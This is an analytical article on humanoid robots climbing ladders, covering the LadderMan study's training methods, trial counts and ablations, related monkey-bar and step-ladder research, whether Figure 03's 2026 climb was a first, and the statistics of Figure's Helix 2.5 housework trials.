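The value of c is 1 when the limb was on a rung in the recording and 0 when it was in the air. The distance from the robot's hand or foot to its target is d, and the software works out the target from the new ladder's dimensions. Both ω and τ are 0.3. If d is in metres, a hand on its target earns 0.30, one 10 cm away earns 0.21 and one 30 cm away earns 0.11.

While a limb is in the air, this formula gives a reward of 1 regardless of the limb's position. It rewards the robot for having each hand and foot in the right place at the right time. The robot learns the route between rungs through the copying term and trial and error.

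Zhao and colleagues also added a reward for the climbing itself. They tested the combination by removing parts of it and checking whether a stable climb emerged within 8,000 rounds of training:

| Rewards used | 55°, rungs 20 cm apart | 65.5°, rungs 24.8 cm apart (as recorded) | 70°, rungs 30 cm apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, contact and climbing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Without the climbing reward | Yes | Yes | No |
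| Without the contact reward | No | Yes | No |
| Ordinary copying of the recording | No | Yes | No |

Ordinary copying worked only on the ladder the person had climbed. The table reports only success or failure, not how close the failures came. The pattern makes sense, because the recorded movement doesn't lift the body far enough on the ladder with widely spaced rungs, and a reward for climbing favors movements that depart from it.

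This matters for Figure because System 0 learned its balance by copying recordings of people. If Figure added ladders to that training without a contact reward or something similar, the policy might have worked only on ladders like the recorded ones. But Figure's later stair training used varied simulated terrain, so its engineers may well have varied the ladders too.

The team trained the experts in 4,096 simulated environments on a single graphics card, which is little hardware by the standards of current AI research. They varied the inclination of each expert's ladder by up to 1° and the rung spacing by up to 1 cm.

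The shape of the simulated robot also mattered. Zhao and colleagues compared several public models of the G1 and found that some used very simplified shapes to detect collisions. This does little harm on a flat floor, but on a ladder the shins and hands make contact often, and small contact errors add up. The team started with the most detailed model and refined its shins, hands and feet.

### Combining the experts

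An expert can't run on a real robot because it needs the ladder's exact position relative to the robot, along with velocities that are available precisely only in simulation. It also specialises in ladders of roughly one shape. The next step, called distillation, was to train one policy to handle all the ladders using only proprioception, a command to climb and depth-camera images.

The simplest method is imitation. The new policy tries to climb in simulation, and the expert for that ladder outputs its own movement for each situation the new policy reaches. Training then adjusts the new policy's network to bring its movements closer to the expert's.

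Imitation has a weakness here because the expert knows exactly where the rung is and can move a foot just clear of it. If the camera leaves the new policy unsure of the rung's height by 2 cm, a policy that copies the expert's path will sometimes catch its toe. It would do better to lift the foot a little higher, which the expert never needs to do.

Zhao and colleagues therefore trained the new policy on imitation and its own results together. Training reduces the loss

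L = L_RL + λ·D_KL(policy ‖ expert)

L_RL is the reinforcement-learning part, which falls as the policy earns more reward. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the policy's choice of movements differs from the expert's, and is zero if they match. λ sets how much that difference counts. The policy would simply copy the expert if λ were very large, and would have to discover climbing by itself if λ were zero.

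Policies of this kind usually treat each joint target as a bell curve around a preferred angle. If the policy's and the expert's curves have the same width σ, the divergence simplifies to

D_KL = Σ(aᵢ − eᵢ)² / (2σ²)

where aᵢ is the policy's preferred angle for joint i and eᵢ is the expert's. With σ at 0.1 radians, a disagreement of 0.05 radians (about 3°) adds 0.125 to the divergence, while one of 0.2 radians adds 2. The policy can therefore make small corrections for its poorer view at little cost. It pays heavily for a completely different way of climbing, unless the extra reward makes up for it.

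### Seeing the rungs

The policy receives a depth image of only 60 by 80 pixels, each of which holds a distance. If the image covers about 60° from top to bottom, each pixel covers about 1°. A rung 25 mm thick is then about three pixels high at half a metre and less than one pixel high at 2 m, the greatest distance the policy uses.

Simulated depth images are clean, while those from a real depth camera have holes and smeared edges. Many teams try to copy these faults in the simulator. Zhao and colleagues added only a little noise to the simulated images, blanked out 5% of the pixels, and concentrated on cleaning up the real ones. They used Fast-FoundationStereo, a neural network other researchers had trained to estimate depth from two camera views. It serves much the same purpose as the stereo model Figure describes for System 0.

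The camera on the G1 isn't rigidly fixed, so the team also shifted the simulated camera by up to 1 cm in any direction and turned it by up to 1.5°. When a rung is half a metre away, a 1.5° turn moves its apparent position by about 13 mm.

The last step, which the team calls rung-focused masking, hides parts of the ladder that the policy doesn't need, especially the side rails. Their shapes vary a lot and are hard to simulate accurately, so hiding them makes a real ladder look more like a simulated one.

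The stereo network ran on an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card, while the climbing policy ran on the robot's own computer. The 4090 is too big and uses too much power for a robot of this size to carry comfortably, so the robot probably sent its camera images to a separate computer, which returned depth data. If so, cutting the robot's data link, the test suggested earlier for Figure 03, would have left it without depth data even though no person was steering. To check for a human operator, an observer would have to inspect the separate computer instead.

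### Thirty climbs on three ladders

Zhao and colleagues tested the robot ten times on each of three real ladders, varying its starting pose. The robot succeeded nine times on ladder A, six times on ladder B and seven times on ladder C. Its policy had trained only in simulation, on ladders of many shapes.

Ten attempts leave a wide range of possible success rates. To find the lower limit for ladder A, we can look for the true rate p at which nine or more successes in ten would happen only 2.5% of the time:

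10·p⁹·(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025

The left side adds the chance of exactly nine successes to the chance of ten, and the solution is p = 0.555. The upper limit is the rate at which nine or fewer successes would happen 2.5% of the time. Solving 1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025 gives 0.997. Together the limits form an exact 95% interval, and the same method works for the other results.

| Robot and ladder | Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
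|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal, 70° | 4 of 4 | 100% | 40% to 100% |
| ANYmal, 90° | 2 of 3 | 67% | 9% to 99% |
| ANYmal, all angles | 10 of 11 | 91% | 59% to 99.8% |
| LadderMan, ladder A | 9 of 10 | 90% | 56% to 99.7% |
| LadderMan, ladder B | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| LadderMan, ladder C | 7 of 10 | 70% | 35% to 93% |
| LadderMan, all three ladders | 22 of 30 | 73% | 54% to 88% |

The intervals again assume independent attempts. The combined rows also depend on the mix of ladders, so they can't be used to predict results for a different mix.

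Ladder B may not have been harder than ladder A. If the policy were equally reliable on both, fifteen successes in twenty attempts would split nine to six, or more unevenly, about 30% of the time. Distinguishing a true success rate of 90% from one of 60% with reasonable confidence would take a little over thirty attempts on each ladder.

Even so, we learn much more from thirty counted attempts than from a selected clip. The robot often succeeds but also fails fairly often, at least on ladders like these.

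Zhao and colleagues also timed LadderMan against one man and one woman. The robot averaged about 3.4 seconds per rung and the people about 3.2. The result is impressive for the robot, but two people are a small sample, and 3.2 seconds per rung is a leisurely pace for a person. If the rungs were 25 cm apart, the robot climbed at about 74 mm per second, roughly six times WAREC-1's best speed in the tests with rung sensing and a sixth of ANYmal's speed.

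In one comparison, the robot climbed three rungs up and three down in 19.3 seconds, and the person took 18.2. If the counted attempts also covered six rungs, a 73% success rate would correspond to about 95% per rung. At that rate, a robot would complete a twenty-rung climb only about 36% of the time. This estimate assumes that every rung is equally risky, which may not be right, since getting on the ladder or changing direction could cause many of the failures.

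### The simulated ladders

The simulation results are better and cover more ladders. The team tested 24 combinations of inclination (55° to 70°) and rung spacing (20 to 30 cm), with 100 attempts on each. The success rate was above 95% for inclinations of 55° to 65° and spacings of 24 to 28 cm. Near the edges of the tested range, it averaged about 57%.

A policy that copied the recorded climb without vision succeeded at most 49% of the time, even on ladders similar to the one in the recording, and almost never on most others. The depth camera therefore made a large difference, including on the most familiar ladder, where the robot's exact starting position still varied.

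The success rate fell from 95% in simulation to 73% on real ladders, but part of that drop may come from the ladders' angle rather than the transfer from simulation. The real ladders were inclined at 64.8° to 69.2°, around or beyond the steep end of the range where the simulated robot did best. A fairer comparison would use the simulated success rate for each real ladder's angle and spacing.

### What happened without each part

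Zhao and colleagues repeated the real-world trials with one part of the system removed at a time, again making ten attempts on each ladder. Including the trials of the complete system, they made 120 attempts.

| Version | Ladder A | Ladder B | Ladder C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete LadderMan | 9/10 | 6/10 | 7/10 | 22/30 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 2/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 2/30 |
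| Without the pretrained stereo model | 3/10 | 0/10 | 2/10 | 5/30 |
| Without rung masking | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/30 |

The small samples matter less here because the differences are so large. Removing the stereo model cut the successes on ladder A from nine to three. The two 95% intervals overlap slightly, but if the model made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear only about 2% of the time. Without masking, all thirty attempts failed, which is compatible with a true success rate of at most about 12%.

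The policy trained only by imitation succeeded in two of thirty attempts, even though the experts it copied could climb. Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement from reinforcement learning to better recovery from errors. That fits the problem described above, since an expert that always has the rungs' correct positions rarely has to recover from misjudging one.

The masking result is a bit worrying for anyone who wants to use such a robot, because the appearance of the rest of the ladder was enough to stop the policy working, even though the rungs were just as visible without the mask. Masking solved this for three ladders. A fixed ladder in a factory might also have a safety cage around it or pipes behind it, and these trials don't show whether the policy could ignore those.

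The ablation also suggests that if the ladder in Figure's video had plain rails and stood against a clean background, it was easier for the robot to see than many industrial ladders would be. Figure could easily test how much this matters by repeating the climb with a few pipes and some clutter behind the rungs.

### What LadderMan leaves to people

An operator uses a keyboard to tell LadderMan whether to climb up or down, and the policy controls where the hands and feet go. A climb in one direction is fully autonomous once someone has started it. In an up-and-down climb, a person may also choose when to turn back. When Adcock described Figure 03's climb, he didn't say whether someone gave similar commands.

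The G1 relies much more on a person when it works at the top of the ladder. After the climb, it switches to another policy, and an operator teleoperates it with a headset, hand controllers and trackers on both ankles. In this way the robot straightened a painting, tightened a light bulb and handed over a box from a high shelf.

The team trained two networks for this stage. One moves the upper body towards the operator's targets, and the other controls the lower body without receiving those targets, so that it can be dedicated to balance. The operator can move an arm without having to steer the legs.

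Zhao and colleagues compared their system with TWIST2, an existing whole-body teleoperation program, by using each to control the robot at the top of the ladder. The robot frequently lost its balance under TWIST2 but stayed stable under their system. They give no trial counts for this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the climbing results.

The system has no dexterous hands, which limits what it can do at the top and probably means that the robot couldn't close its fingers firmly around a rung. The earlier calculation suggests that it hardly needed to at inclinations of 65° to 69°.

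Zhao and colleagues say they mainly tested ladders up to 75°, and that vertical ladders involve larger contact forces and smaller margins for balance, and might need a different way of climbing. Figure 03's climb required more of the hands than any of LadderMan's real climbs if its ladder was close to vertical, but may have required fairly little of them if it leaned as much as the ladders in those tests.

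### Swinging along monkey bars

LadderMan seems to be the only learned humanoid ladder climb from 2025 or 2026 with both a published method and counted trials. Two later papers, from August and September, discuss it as existing work and don't name another. The August paper, *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (Ongan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes a related skill, in which a robot jumps up to a set of monkey bars, swings along them and jumps down.

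On monkey bars, which are like a ladder laid flat overhead, a robot's arms carry its whole weight. The team used a PM-01, a robot made by the Chinese company EngineAI, and replaced its hands with steel hooks that could fit around a bar up to 60 mm thick. The robot let go of a bar by turning its wrist.

The training resembled LadderMan's: separate teachers learned to jump up, swing and jump down, and one student learned from all of them. None of the teachers used recordings of people. The student received distance measurements from a lidar (a laser scanner) on the robot's head. During training it also had to predict the position and direction of the nearest bar, which helped it learn to pick a few useful points out of each scan.

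The robot completed the whole sequence in 14 of 15 attempts on three sets of bars (95% confidence interval 68% to 99.8%). In the one failure, a hook didn't reach the next bar. The team had also tested the policy in a second simulator, not used in training, where it succeeded in 47 of 60 attempts. That rate is lower than on the real bars, but the simulated set included higher bars that were harder to jump to.

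An operator gave the robot a single goal position, and the robot then acted on its own with its policy running onboard. This is a well-documented example of full autonomy on thin bars, with a higher success rate than LadderMan. But because the robot used steel hooks on level bars, its success rate is a poor guide to how often a robot with ordinary hands would succeed in climbing an upright ladder.

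### Hot motors and sagging batteries

The monkey-bar study also deals with a problem that a short climbing video can hide. Its robot's shoulder and elbow motors heated up during several swings near their torque limit. Ongan and colleagues estimated this with a running value I, which starts at 0 and reaches its limit at 1:

change in I per second = ρ − I/5

Here ρ is the motor torque divided by a reference of 40 N·m. The first term represents heating and the second cooling. At a fifth of the reference torque, or 8 N·m, the value slowly approaches its limit. At half, or 20 N·m, it reaches the limit in about 2.6 seconds. The team chose the numbers using failures on the real robot, and penalised the policy whenever the value for an arm motor rose above 0.8.

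The earlier example of a planned climb on a vertical ladder put a load of 31 N·m on one elbow. By this formula, a PM-01's elbow could hold that for only about 1.5 seconds. Figure 03 may have much stronger or better-cooled motors, but moving slowly isn't necessarily safe, because it prolongs each hold. Training a policy with such a penalty favors short one-handed holds, whereas a planner that checks only the torque limit at each posture doesn't account for how long a hold lasts.

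The battery's voltage drop under load also caused trouble. In the team's model, the voltage falls from 51 V by 0.0375 V for every newton-metre of torque, summed over all the joints. A total of 400 N·m lowers it to 36 V, which weakens every motor when the robot needs the most torque. Before the team included the voltage drop in training, the jump to the bars drew enough current to make the robot lose power. Afterwards, this didn't happen in any of the real trials.

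A ladder climb doesn't need such a jump, so the voltage would probably fall less. The heat is likely to matter more, especially on a tall ladder or when the robot carries tools on its back. Counted trials on short ladders, including LadderMan's, provide little evidence about heat.

### Getting over an edge

*APEX* (2026) covers a skill closer to the dismount at the top. A G1 learned six movements, which training then combined into a single policy that chooses among them based on the terrain ahead. The robot could get past platforms 0.8 m high, about 114% of its leg length, without further training on real platforms. Unlike a rung, a platform gives the hands and knees a broad surface to push on, so the result shows only some of the skills a complete ladder climb would need.

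KAIST's robot reached the top of the ladder at the 2013 trials using planned movements and human operators, but the team still had to teach its newest humanoid to do so. In September 2025, Asia Business Daily's *KAIST Independently Develops Lower Body Platform for Next-Generation Humanoid Robots* listed ladder climbing among the team's plans. The new robot could already run at 3.25 m per second and get over height differences of more than 30 cm. A team's earlier success with that approach evidently doesn't carry over automatically to a new machine.

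### General controllers on a step ladder

In *Fiatlux*, the September paper, Bushuyeu and colleagues divided the simulated light-bulb test into twelve tasks, four of which involve climbing up or down a step ladder. They tested GR00T N1.7, a general robot-control model from NVIDIA that takes images and a written instruction, without training it on any of the tasks. Paired with a separate leg controller, it failed every attempt at all twelve. Its overall score, which includes credit for partial progress, was 0.088, nearly the same as the 0.086 for a program that only held the robot's standing posture.

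Operators using teleoperation completed each of the eight parts that didn't involve climbing at least ten times, including moving the ladder and picking up a bulb. They didn't complete any of the climbing parts. The robot could keep its balance when the team placed it on the top step, with or without a bulb, but nobody got it there from the floor.

During those attempts, a program called GEAR-SONIC controlled the legs. Its developers trained it to follow a wide range of human movements, which is broadly how Figure trained System 0. The failures are consistent with TWIST2's trouble at the top of LadderMan's ladder. Being able to copy human movements on the floor doesn't seem to be enough for climbing ladders, at least with these controllers.

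That makes it more likely that Figure trained its robot specifically on ladders, even if it used the general System 0. But the evidence is indirect. The *Fiatlux* operators couldn't feel the load on the simulated robot's hands and feet, so they may have caused some of the failures. The G1 is also much shorter than Figure 03 relative to the height of each step.

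## Was it the first?

By August 2026, humanoid robots had been climbing ladders for more than twelve years, and at least one had done it without anyone steering it. Figure 03's climb could therefore be a first only in a narrower sense.

### Where the word came from

In its article summary, Geekweek Interia called Figure 03 the first humanoid to climb a ladder without human help. In the article, the journalist Dawid Długosz made the broader claim that the robot did something for the first time in the history of robotics, which would cover robots of every shape.

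Długosz doesn't attribute either version to Figure. He says only that the company called the climb another milestone, which doesn't imply that no one had done it before. Adcock's sentence, as humanoid.guide quotes it, doesn't contain the word "first", and neither that site nor TechRepublic adds it. Unless there is another statement from Figure or Adcock, the claim that the climb was a first is Interia's own.

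In January, Figure called its dishwasher run the "longest horizon, most complex task completed autonomously by a humanoid robot to date", as Ngo reported. If the company had believed that no humanoid had climbed a ladder autonomously before, it would probably have said so in August. The omission is only modest evidence, since Adcock's post was very short, but it is a reason not to attribute the claim to him.

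### The climbs side by side

The years given for the laboratory robots are publication years. A dash marks missing information. WAREC-1 is about the size of an ordinary humanoid, though it isn't one.

| Year | Robot | Height | Ladder inclination | Human role | Vision | Trials reported | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Hubo (KAIST) | – | 60° | Operators decided when to go on | Video for the operators | 1 of 1 | Yes |
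| 2016 | HRP-2 | – | 90° | None in the shorter climb | None | Several, not counted | Yes |
| 2017 | E2-DR | 1.68 m | – | – | Cameras on the head; use unclear | – | In part |
| 2017 to 2021 | WAREC-1 | 1.69 m | 90° | Entered commands and approved some steps | Proximity sensors on the hooks | 195 of 200 single grasps | Yes |
| 2024 | RHP Friends | – | Step ladder, angle – | None while climbing | – | – | Yes |
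| June 2026 | Unitree G1 (LadderMan) | 1.3 m | 64.8° to 69.2° | Chose up or down | Depth camera on the robot | 22 of 30 | Yes |
| August 2026 | Figure 03 | 1.73 m | Unknown | None, according to Adcock | Unknown | Unknown | No |

### First up a ladder, or first without an operator

The claim that Figure 03 was first in the whole history of robotics is the easiest to reject. Toshiba's four-gripper ladder-climbing robot for nuclear plants dates from 1989, and even if we count only autonomous climbs, a small four-legged robot did it before Figure 03. IEEE Spectrum's *Quadruped Robots Can Climb Ladders Now* describes a 7 kg robot from Tokyo Metropolitan University whose feet have a kind of opposable thumb for gripping rungs. It climbs vertical ladders fully autonomously, without handrails. At the top, it grips the last rung with its hind legs and pushes itself onto the platform, a step that Figure's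 clip may not include. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2019 paper on this ability.

The small robot's developers had trained it on that specific ladder, and the robot needed five tries to climb it. It would be useful to know whether Figure 03 was also trained on the ladder it climbed, and how many tries it needed.

KAIST's Hubo climbed to the top of a ladder in front of judges in December 2013, so Figure 03 was not the first humanoid to climb one.

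Interia's summary is a little harder to refute because it specifies that the robot had no human help. KAIST's operators helped decide when their robot continued, so its climb isn't a counterexample to this claim. HRP-2's shorter climb is, because nobody intervened, although someone could object that putting its feet on the first two rungs and coming back down barely counts as a climb. RHP Friends is a stronger counterexample because it went up and down a step ladder autonomously and was teleoperated only for the job at the top.

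Luo and colleagues also state that DRC-Hubo could mount, climb and dismount ladders autonomously. This is weaker evidence than the other two climbs. Operators stepped in during the rehearsal, so "autonomously" may refer only to how the software planned and carried out the movements.

LadderMan is the best-documented counterexample. Its policy chose every hand and foot movement on three real ladders, and the team counted the failures. A person told the robot, a G1, whether to go up or down. If that command means the climb wasn't autonomous, then a climb started by pressing a button wouldn't be either, and Adcock's description doesn't rule out that Figure 03's climb started that way.

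Figure has also denied teleoperation before. When the company unveiled the robot in 2025, Adcock said that "nothing in this film is teleoperated", according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Even if such a denial is true and important, it does not make the ladder climb a first.

### First with vision, or on several ladders

A humanoid that looks at the rungs as it climbs is more impressive than one replaying a movement. LadderMan used a camera on the robot to see the rungs, and it was published about two months before Adcock posted his clip. Figure may have had a robot climbing privately before then, but Zhao and colleagues must also have finished their thirty trials before publishing. Without dated records from either laboratory, the only fair comparison is by publication date, which puts LadderMan first.

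Figure 03 may not belong in this category. The company reportedly said the robot used Helix without a scripted sequence, which makes vision likely. But a robot can sometimes climb a familiar ladder without vision. In Zhao and colleagues' simulations, a policy without vision succeeded up to 49% of the time on ladders close to the one in its training recording. At a 49% success rate, a team would need about two attempts, on average, to film a success.

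LadderMan came earlier, but the network that turned its camera images into distances ran on a desktop graphics card, probably in a separate computer. Figure 03's climb could therefore still be the first vision-guided ladder climb by a humanoid with all its computing on board. To support that claim, Figure would have to show a climb with the robot's wireless link switched off. It would also have to show that the cameras mattered, for instance by covering them in some runs and showing that the robot climbed worse.

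Figure has shown only one ladder, so it has no published basis for claiming to be first with one policy that works across different ladders. LadderMan has a good claim to this, though the evidence is slightly weaker than its total of 22 successes in 30 attempts suggests. The robot did best on Ladder A, which was custom-built and which the team had used when recording its human climber. Ladders B and C were commercial products, so they are a better test of unfamiliar shapes. The robot succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts on those two, or 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 85%.

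The same paper lists rungs of 60 by 8 cm on ladder A, 28 by 8 cm on ladder B and 30 by 20 cm on ladder C. Those dimensions suggest that the real ladders had flat treads, though the simulated ones included cylindrical rungs. A tread 20 cm deep gives a foot much more support than a one-inch bar and is easier for a camera to see.

Figure 03 may still have been the first humanoid to use its own vision to climb a ladder with thin round rungs, if the ladder in Figure's video had such rungs. Figure could confirm this by measuring them, but would also have to show that the robot was using its cameras. The claim would also depend on whether Honda's E2-DR had already done the same. That robot had cameras on its head, but Honda released few details of how it used them.

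### First with ordinary hands

Another version of the claim is that Figure 03 was the first full-size humanoid to climb a ladder with unmodified five-fingered hands. This may well be true.

"Full-size" has no agreed definition, but Figure 03 qualifies by any sensible one. Figure lists it at 1.73 m, and The Decoder gave 1.68 m when the robot came out. The G1 is much shorter. It also lacks dexterous hands, which Zhao and colleagues name as a limitation. HRP-2 had grippers that its team found inadequate, WAREC-1 had hooks, and the MIT and ViGIR teams at the 2013 trials replaced their robots' hands with hooks for the ladder.

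The robots most likely to disprove this version of the claim are E2-DR, which was 1.68 m tall and climbed a ladder nine years earlier, and RHP Friends. Verifying the claim requires knowing what those two had at the ends of their arms and whether Figure 03 was wearing its standard hands, without stiffened fingers or a special glove. Figure hasn't said whether it was.

Climbing with fingers can be hard, as the hand model in *Fiatlux* illustrates. One version of the simulated G1 in that test has a commercial multi-fingered hand, and Bushuyeu and colleagues cap its torque at 0.5 N·m to protect the hardware. Suppose that limit applies to each finger's main joint, and a rung presses on the finger 4 cm from that joint. The force the finger can resist is

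F = τ/r = 0.5/0.04 = 12.5 N

where τ is the torque and r is the distance. Four fingers together can resist 50 N. The 60 kg robot in the earlier example needed a pull of about 120 N to stay on a vertical ladder, so a hand this weak would open if it held on alone. Some hands can hold more than their motors can lift, because their gears lock when something pulls on the fingers. Figure's launch post doesn't give enough information to repeat the calculation for Figure 03.

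On a ladder at 70°, the same robot would lean on the rungs and hardly need its fingers, so this version of the claim could be true and still not be very significant. It would be much more significant if Figure showed that the ladder was close to vertical and that the robot held on with its fingers whenever it had only one hand on the ladder.

### First in volume production

Interia's article and the other coverage mention Figure's production numbers alongside the climb, which suggests another version of the claim to be first, that no robot in volume production had climbed a ladder before. Figure somewhat encourages this version by saying in its launch post that it engineered Figure 03 "from the ground-up for high-volume manufacturing".

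But the G1 was also a production robot. A news video transcribed on VoiceTube, a language-learning site, reports that Unitree released footage of the G1 jumping, spinning and climbing stairs to mark its upgrade to a "mass production model". *Unitree Robotics*, a profile from the World Intellectual Property Organization, lists the G1 at $14,000, up to 70% below the industry average. Zhao and colleagues used a G1 without hardware modifications, so LadderMan also disproves this version of the claim, if we accept Unitree's description of its product.

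Someone could defend the claim by setting a minimum monthly robot output that Figure reaches and Unitree doesn't. That would be reasonable if they had an independent reason for the number, but choosing it after seeing both companies' output would guarantee the answer.

The claim could also be narrowed to full-size humanoids in volume production. That would exclude the G1 because of its height and E2-DR because Honda built it as an experimental robot. Figure 03 may be the first humanoid that meets both conditions to climb a ladder, and that combination has some practical meaning for a buyer.

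We should be a bit suspicious of claims to be first that need this many conditions, though. The six versions of the claim considered here for humanoids use about six yes-or-no properties, such as whether the robot used vision and whether it was full-size. Six such properties can combine in 64 (2⁶) ways, and the seven robots in the table can fill at most seven of them, so almost any new robot that climbs a ladder will be the first of its exact kind.

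### Did another company get there earlier?

The surviving versions of the claim also depend on what Figure's competitors have shown. Many of them have robots that climb stairs. PNDbotics, a Chinese robot maker, brought its full-size Adam humanoid to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, less than two weeks before Adcock's post. Gasgoo's *WAIC 2026* (2026) lists stair climbing, teleoperation and picking up objects among the demonstrations at its booth, but not ladder climbing.

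In November, the Chinese company AGIBOT showed its A3 Ultra climbing stairs, squeezing sideways through narrow gaps and getting past obstacles. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot navigates complex terrain on the fly* (2026) describes the robot as autonomous and able to adjust its movements in real time but, again, does not mention a ladder. The video came out three months after Figure's climb, so it could not have been first anyway, but it gives some idea of what a competitor thought worth showing.

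There is no known ladder climb by another humanoid company from 2025 or 2026. This slightly supports the narrow versions of the claim but can't confirm them, because companies post many short clips, some only on Chinese platforms, and a climb might appear for a few seconds in a video about something else.

Research papers don't help much with this gap. Bushuyeu and colleagues, writing in September, call LadderMan the closest earlier work to their own and don't mention Figure 03. Their survey covers methods and benchmarks, so it could easily leave out a company's ladder video that has no published method, whether Figure's or a rival's.

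### Why the climb could still be an advance

The best argument for the climb's importance holds even if it wasn't the first, and rests partly on the robot's size. The torque a joint needs to hold a pose grows with the robot's weight and the length of its limbs. Scaling a 1.3 m robot up to 1.73 m with the same proportions would multiply its lengths by 1.33, its weight by 1.33³ (about 2.4), and the torque needed at each joint by 1.33⁴ (about 3.1).

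Figure 03 is a different design from the G1, with bigger motors. It can also reach the next rung more easily, which helps on a ladder built for adults. But it is heavier, so it puts more load on its hands and does more damage if it falls. Success with a G1 therefore didn't guarantee that a robot of Figure 03's size could do the same.

Another argument is that Figure built this robot for chores. Many of the earlier climbers were disaster-response machines, and several had hooks or grippers suited to holding bars. If Figure 03 climbed with the same hands it uses for cups and towels, Figure has avoided a trade-off that earlier teams often accepted. A customer who needs a robot to fetch things and occasionally climb a ladder wouldn't have to buy two robots or change the hands between tasks.

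The most interesting possibility is that the network that climbs stairs also climbed the ladder, with the same weights. That would suggest Figure can add difficult skills to one controller without building each from scratch. In its April post, Figure wrote that stairs were "only the first use case" for a design that should allow a much broader class of behaviours. A ladder is a good test of that prediction because the robot must use its hands and stand on narrow rungs instead of broad steps.

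LadderMan's climbing policy only climbs, and the G1 switches to a different policy to work at the top. None of the robots in the table has a published record of walking up to a ladder, climbing it, stepping off and continuing up a staircase under one visual policy. That would be a more useful first for a humanoid than the one Interia reported, but Figure hasn't claimed it.

LadderMan is probably the bigger step for other researchers at the moment. Zhao and colleagues say they will release their training code and finished policies, so a laboratory with a G1 could repeat the climb and try to improve on it. Figure's clip gives other teams reason to believe that a larger robot can do it too, but little help in building one.

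## What counted trials and workplace records show

The ladder clip included no count of trials, but Figure did report one for housework in its September test of Helix 2.5. Figure 03 robots tried to fold towels, tidy up toys and make beds in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. Figure also has a longer but less detailed record from a BMW car factory.

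### Housework in 30 unfamiliar homes

The counts below are from Figure's chart, as copied by 박정환 (2026) in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*.

| Chore | Needed for success | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | All four folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 in the basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
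| Making the bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners at the head of the bed, duvet spread out | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Total | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

The policies in the two columns had the same design and the same training on the chores, but one started that training from random weights and the other from a network already trained on Index, Figure's large dataset of human behaviour.

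Reports give different rates without pretraining because Figure's post is inconsistent. Its text gives 9%, while its chart gives 8%, rounded from 35 out of 420 (8.3%). IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026) uses the lower number, and Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) uses the higher one. The 522% improvement in 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) follows from the rounded 9% and 56%, whereas the counts give 577%.

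Figure calls the test zero-shot because it collected no data in the 30 homes and kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the chore training. The robots had learned all three chores from data collected elsewhere, and each chore used a separately tuned version of the network. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the field say the model doesn't generalise at all. That criticism seems too strong, given how often the robots coped with new rooms and objects. It would be fairer as a comment on new chores, which these trials didn't test.

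A robot that folded three of the four towels got no credit, and a trial also failed if a person had to step in for safety. Tasks had time limits, such as one minute per toy and three minutes per towel. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes the comparison as blind, which presumably means the people scoring it didn't know which policy was running.

Because a trial needed every item to succeed, the chores with more items look harder than they are. If each item had the same chance of success, independently of the others, the rates per item would be:

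toys: 0.40^(1/14) ≈ 94%

towels: 0.62^(1/4) ≈ 89%

By this measure the robot was better with toys than with towels, although it finished the tidying much less often. The rates per item include second tries, which a robot may not get while climbing. In one clip that 智东西 describes, the robot missed the last object, changed its angle and picked it up.

Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with Helix 02, which had trained on data from the place where Figure tested it. 智东西 reports that Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much chore data and none from the test homes. This result is probably the more useful one for customers, who wouldn't have to let engineers record data in their homes first.

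More pretraining should further reduce the error in predicting recorded actions. Figure trained four models on different amounts of Index data, up to an eightfold difference, and found that this error fell steadily as the data increased. It could forecast the largest model's error to within 0.54%. But prediction error doesn't measure how often robots complete chores, so we can't use this trend to work out when they will rarely fail.

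### Why 420 trials count for fewer

Trials in the same home tend to have similar results, so 420 trials in 30 homes provide less information than one trial in each of 420 homes. For example, if one home has a cramped bedroom with an unusually low bed, the robot may fail there every time, and its fifth failure adds very little to what we know about other homes.

A standard formula estimates how many independent trials they are worth:

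n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Here n is the number of trials, m is the number per home, and ρ measures how alike the results within a home are, from 0 (the home makes no difference) to 1 (every trial in a home has the same result). The published totals don't show how many trials took place in each home, but the average was 14. The numbers can't have been equal for each chore, since 140 isn't a multiple of 30.

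| ρ | Equivalent independent trials | 95% interval for the 56% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 420 | 52% to 61% |
| 0.1 | 183 | 49% to 64% |
| 0.3 | 86 | 46% to 67% |
| 1 | 30 | 39% to 74% |

The values of ρ are illustrative. The true value may be fairly low across all three chores, because a bed that is hard to make doesn't make the towels harder to fold. It is probably higher among trials of the same chore.

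Even if each home counted as a single trial, the gap between 56% with pretraining and 8% without it would be more than four times its standard error, so the benefit would still be clear. The 56% rate is less certain, and applies only to homes like the ones Figure rented, which were all in one region.

Adcock posted four hours of footage, which can't show every trial at normal speed. In the demonstration 智东西 watched, folding four towels took more than five minutes. At that pace, the 87 successful towel trials alone would last over seven hours. The counts are therefore better evidence than the footage, although Figure ran and scored the test itself.

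### Figure 02's hours at BMW

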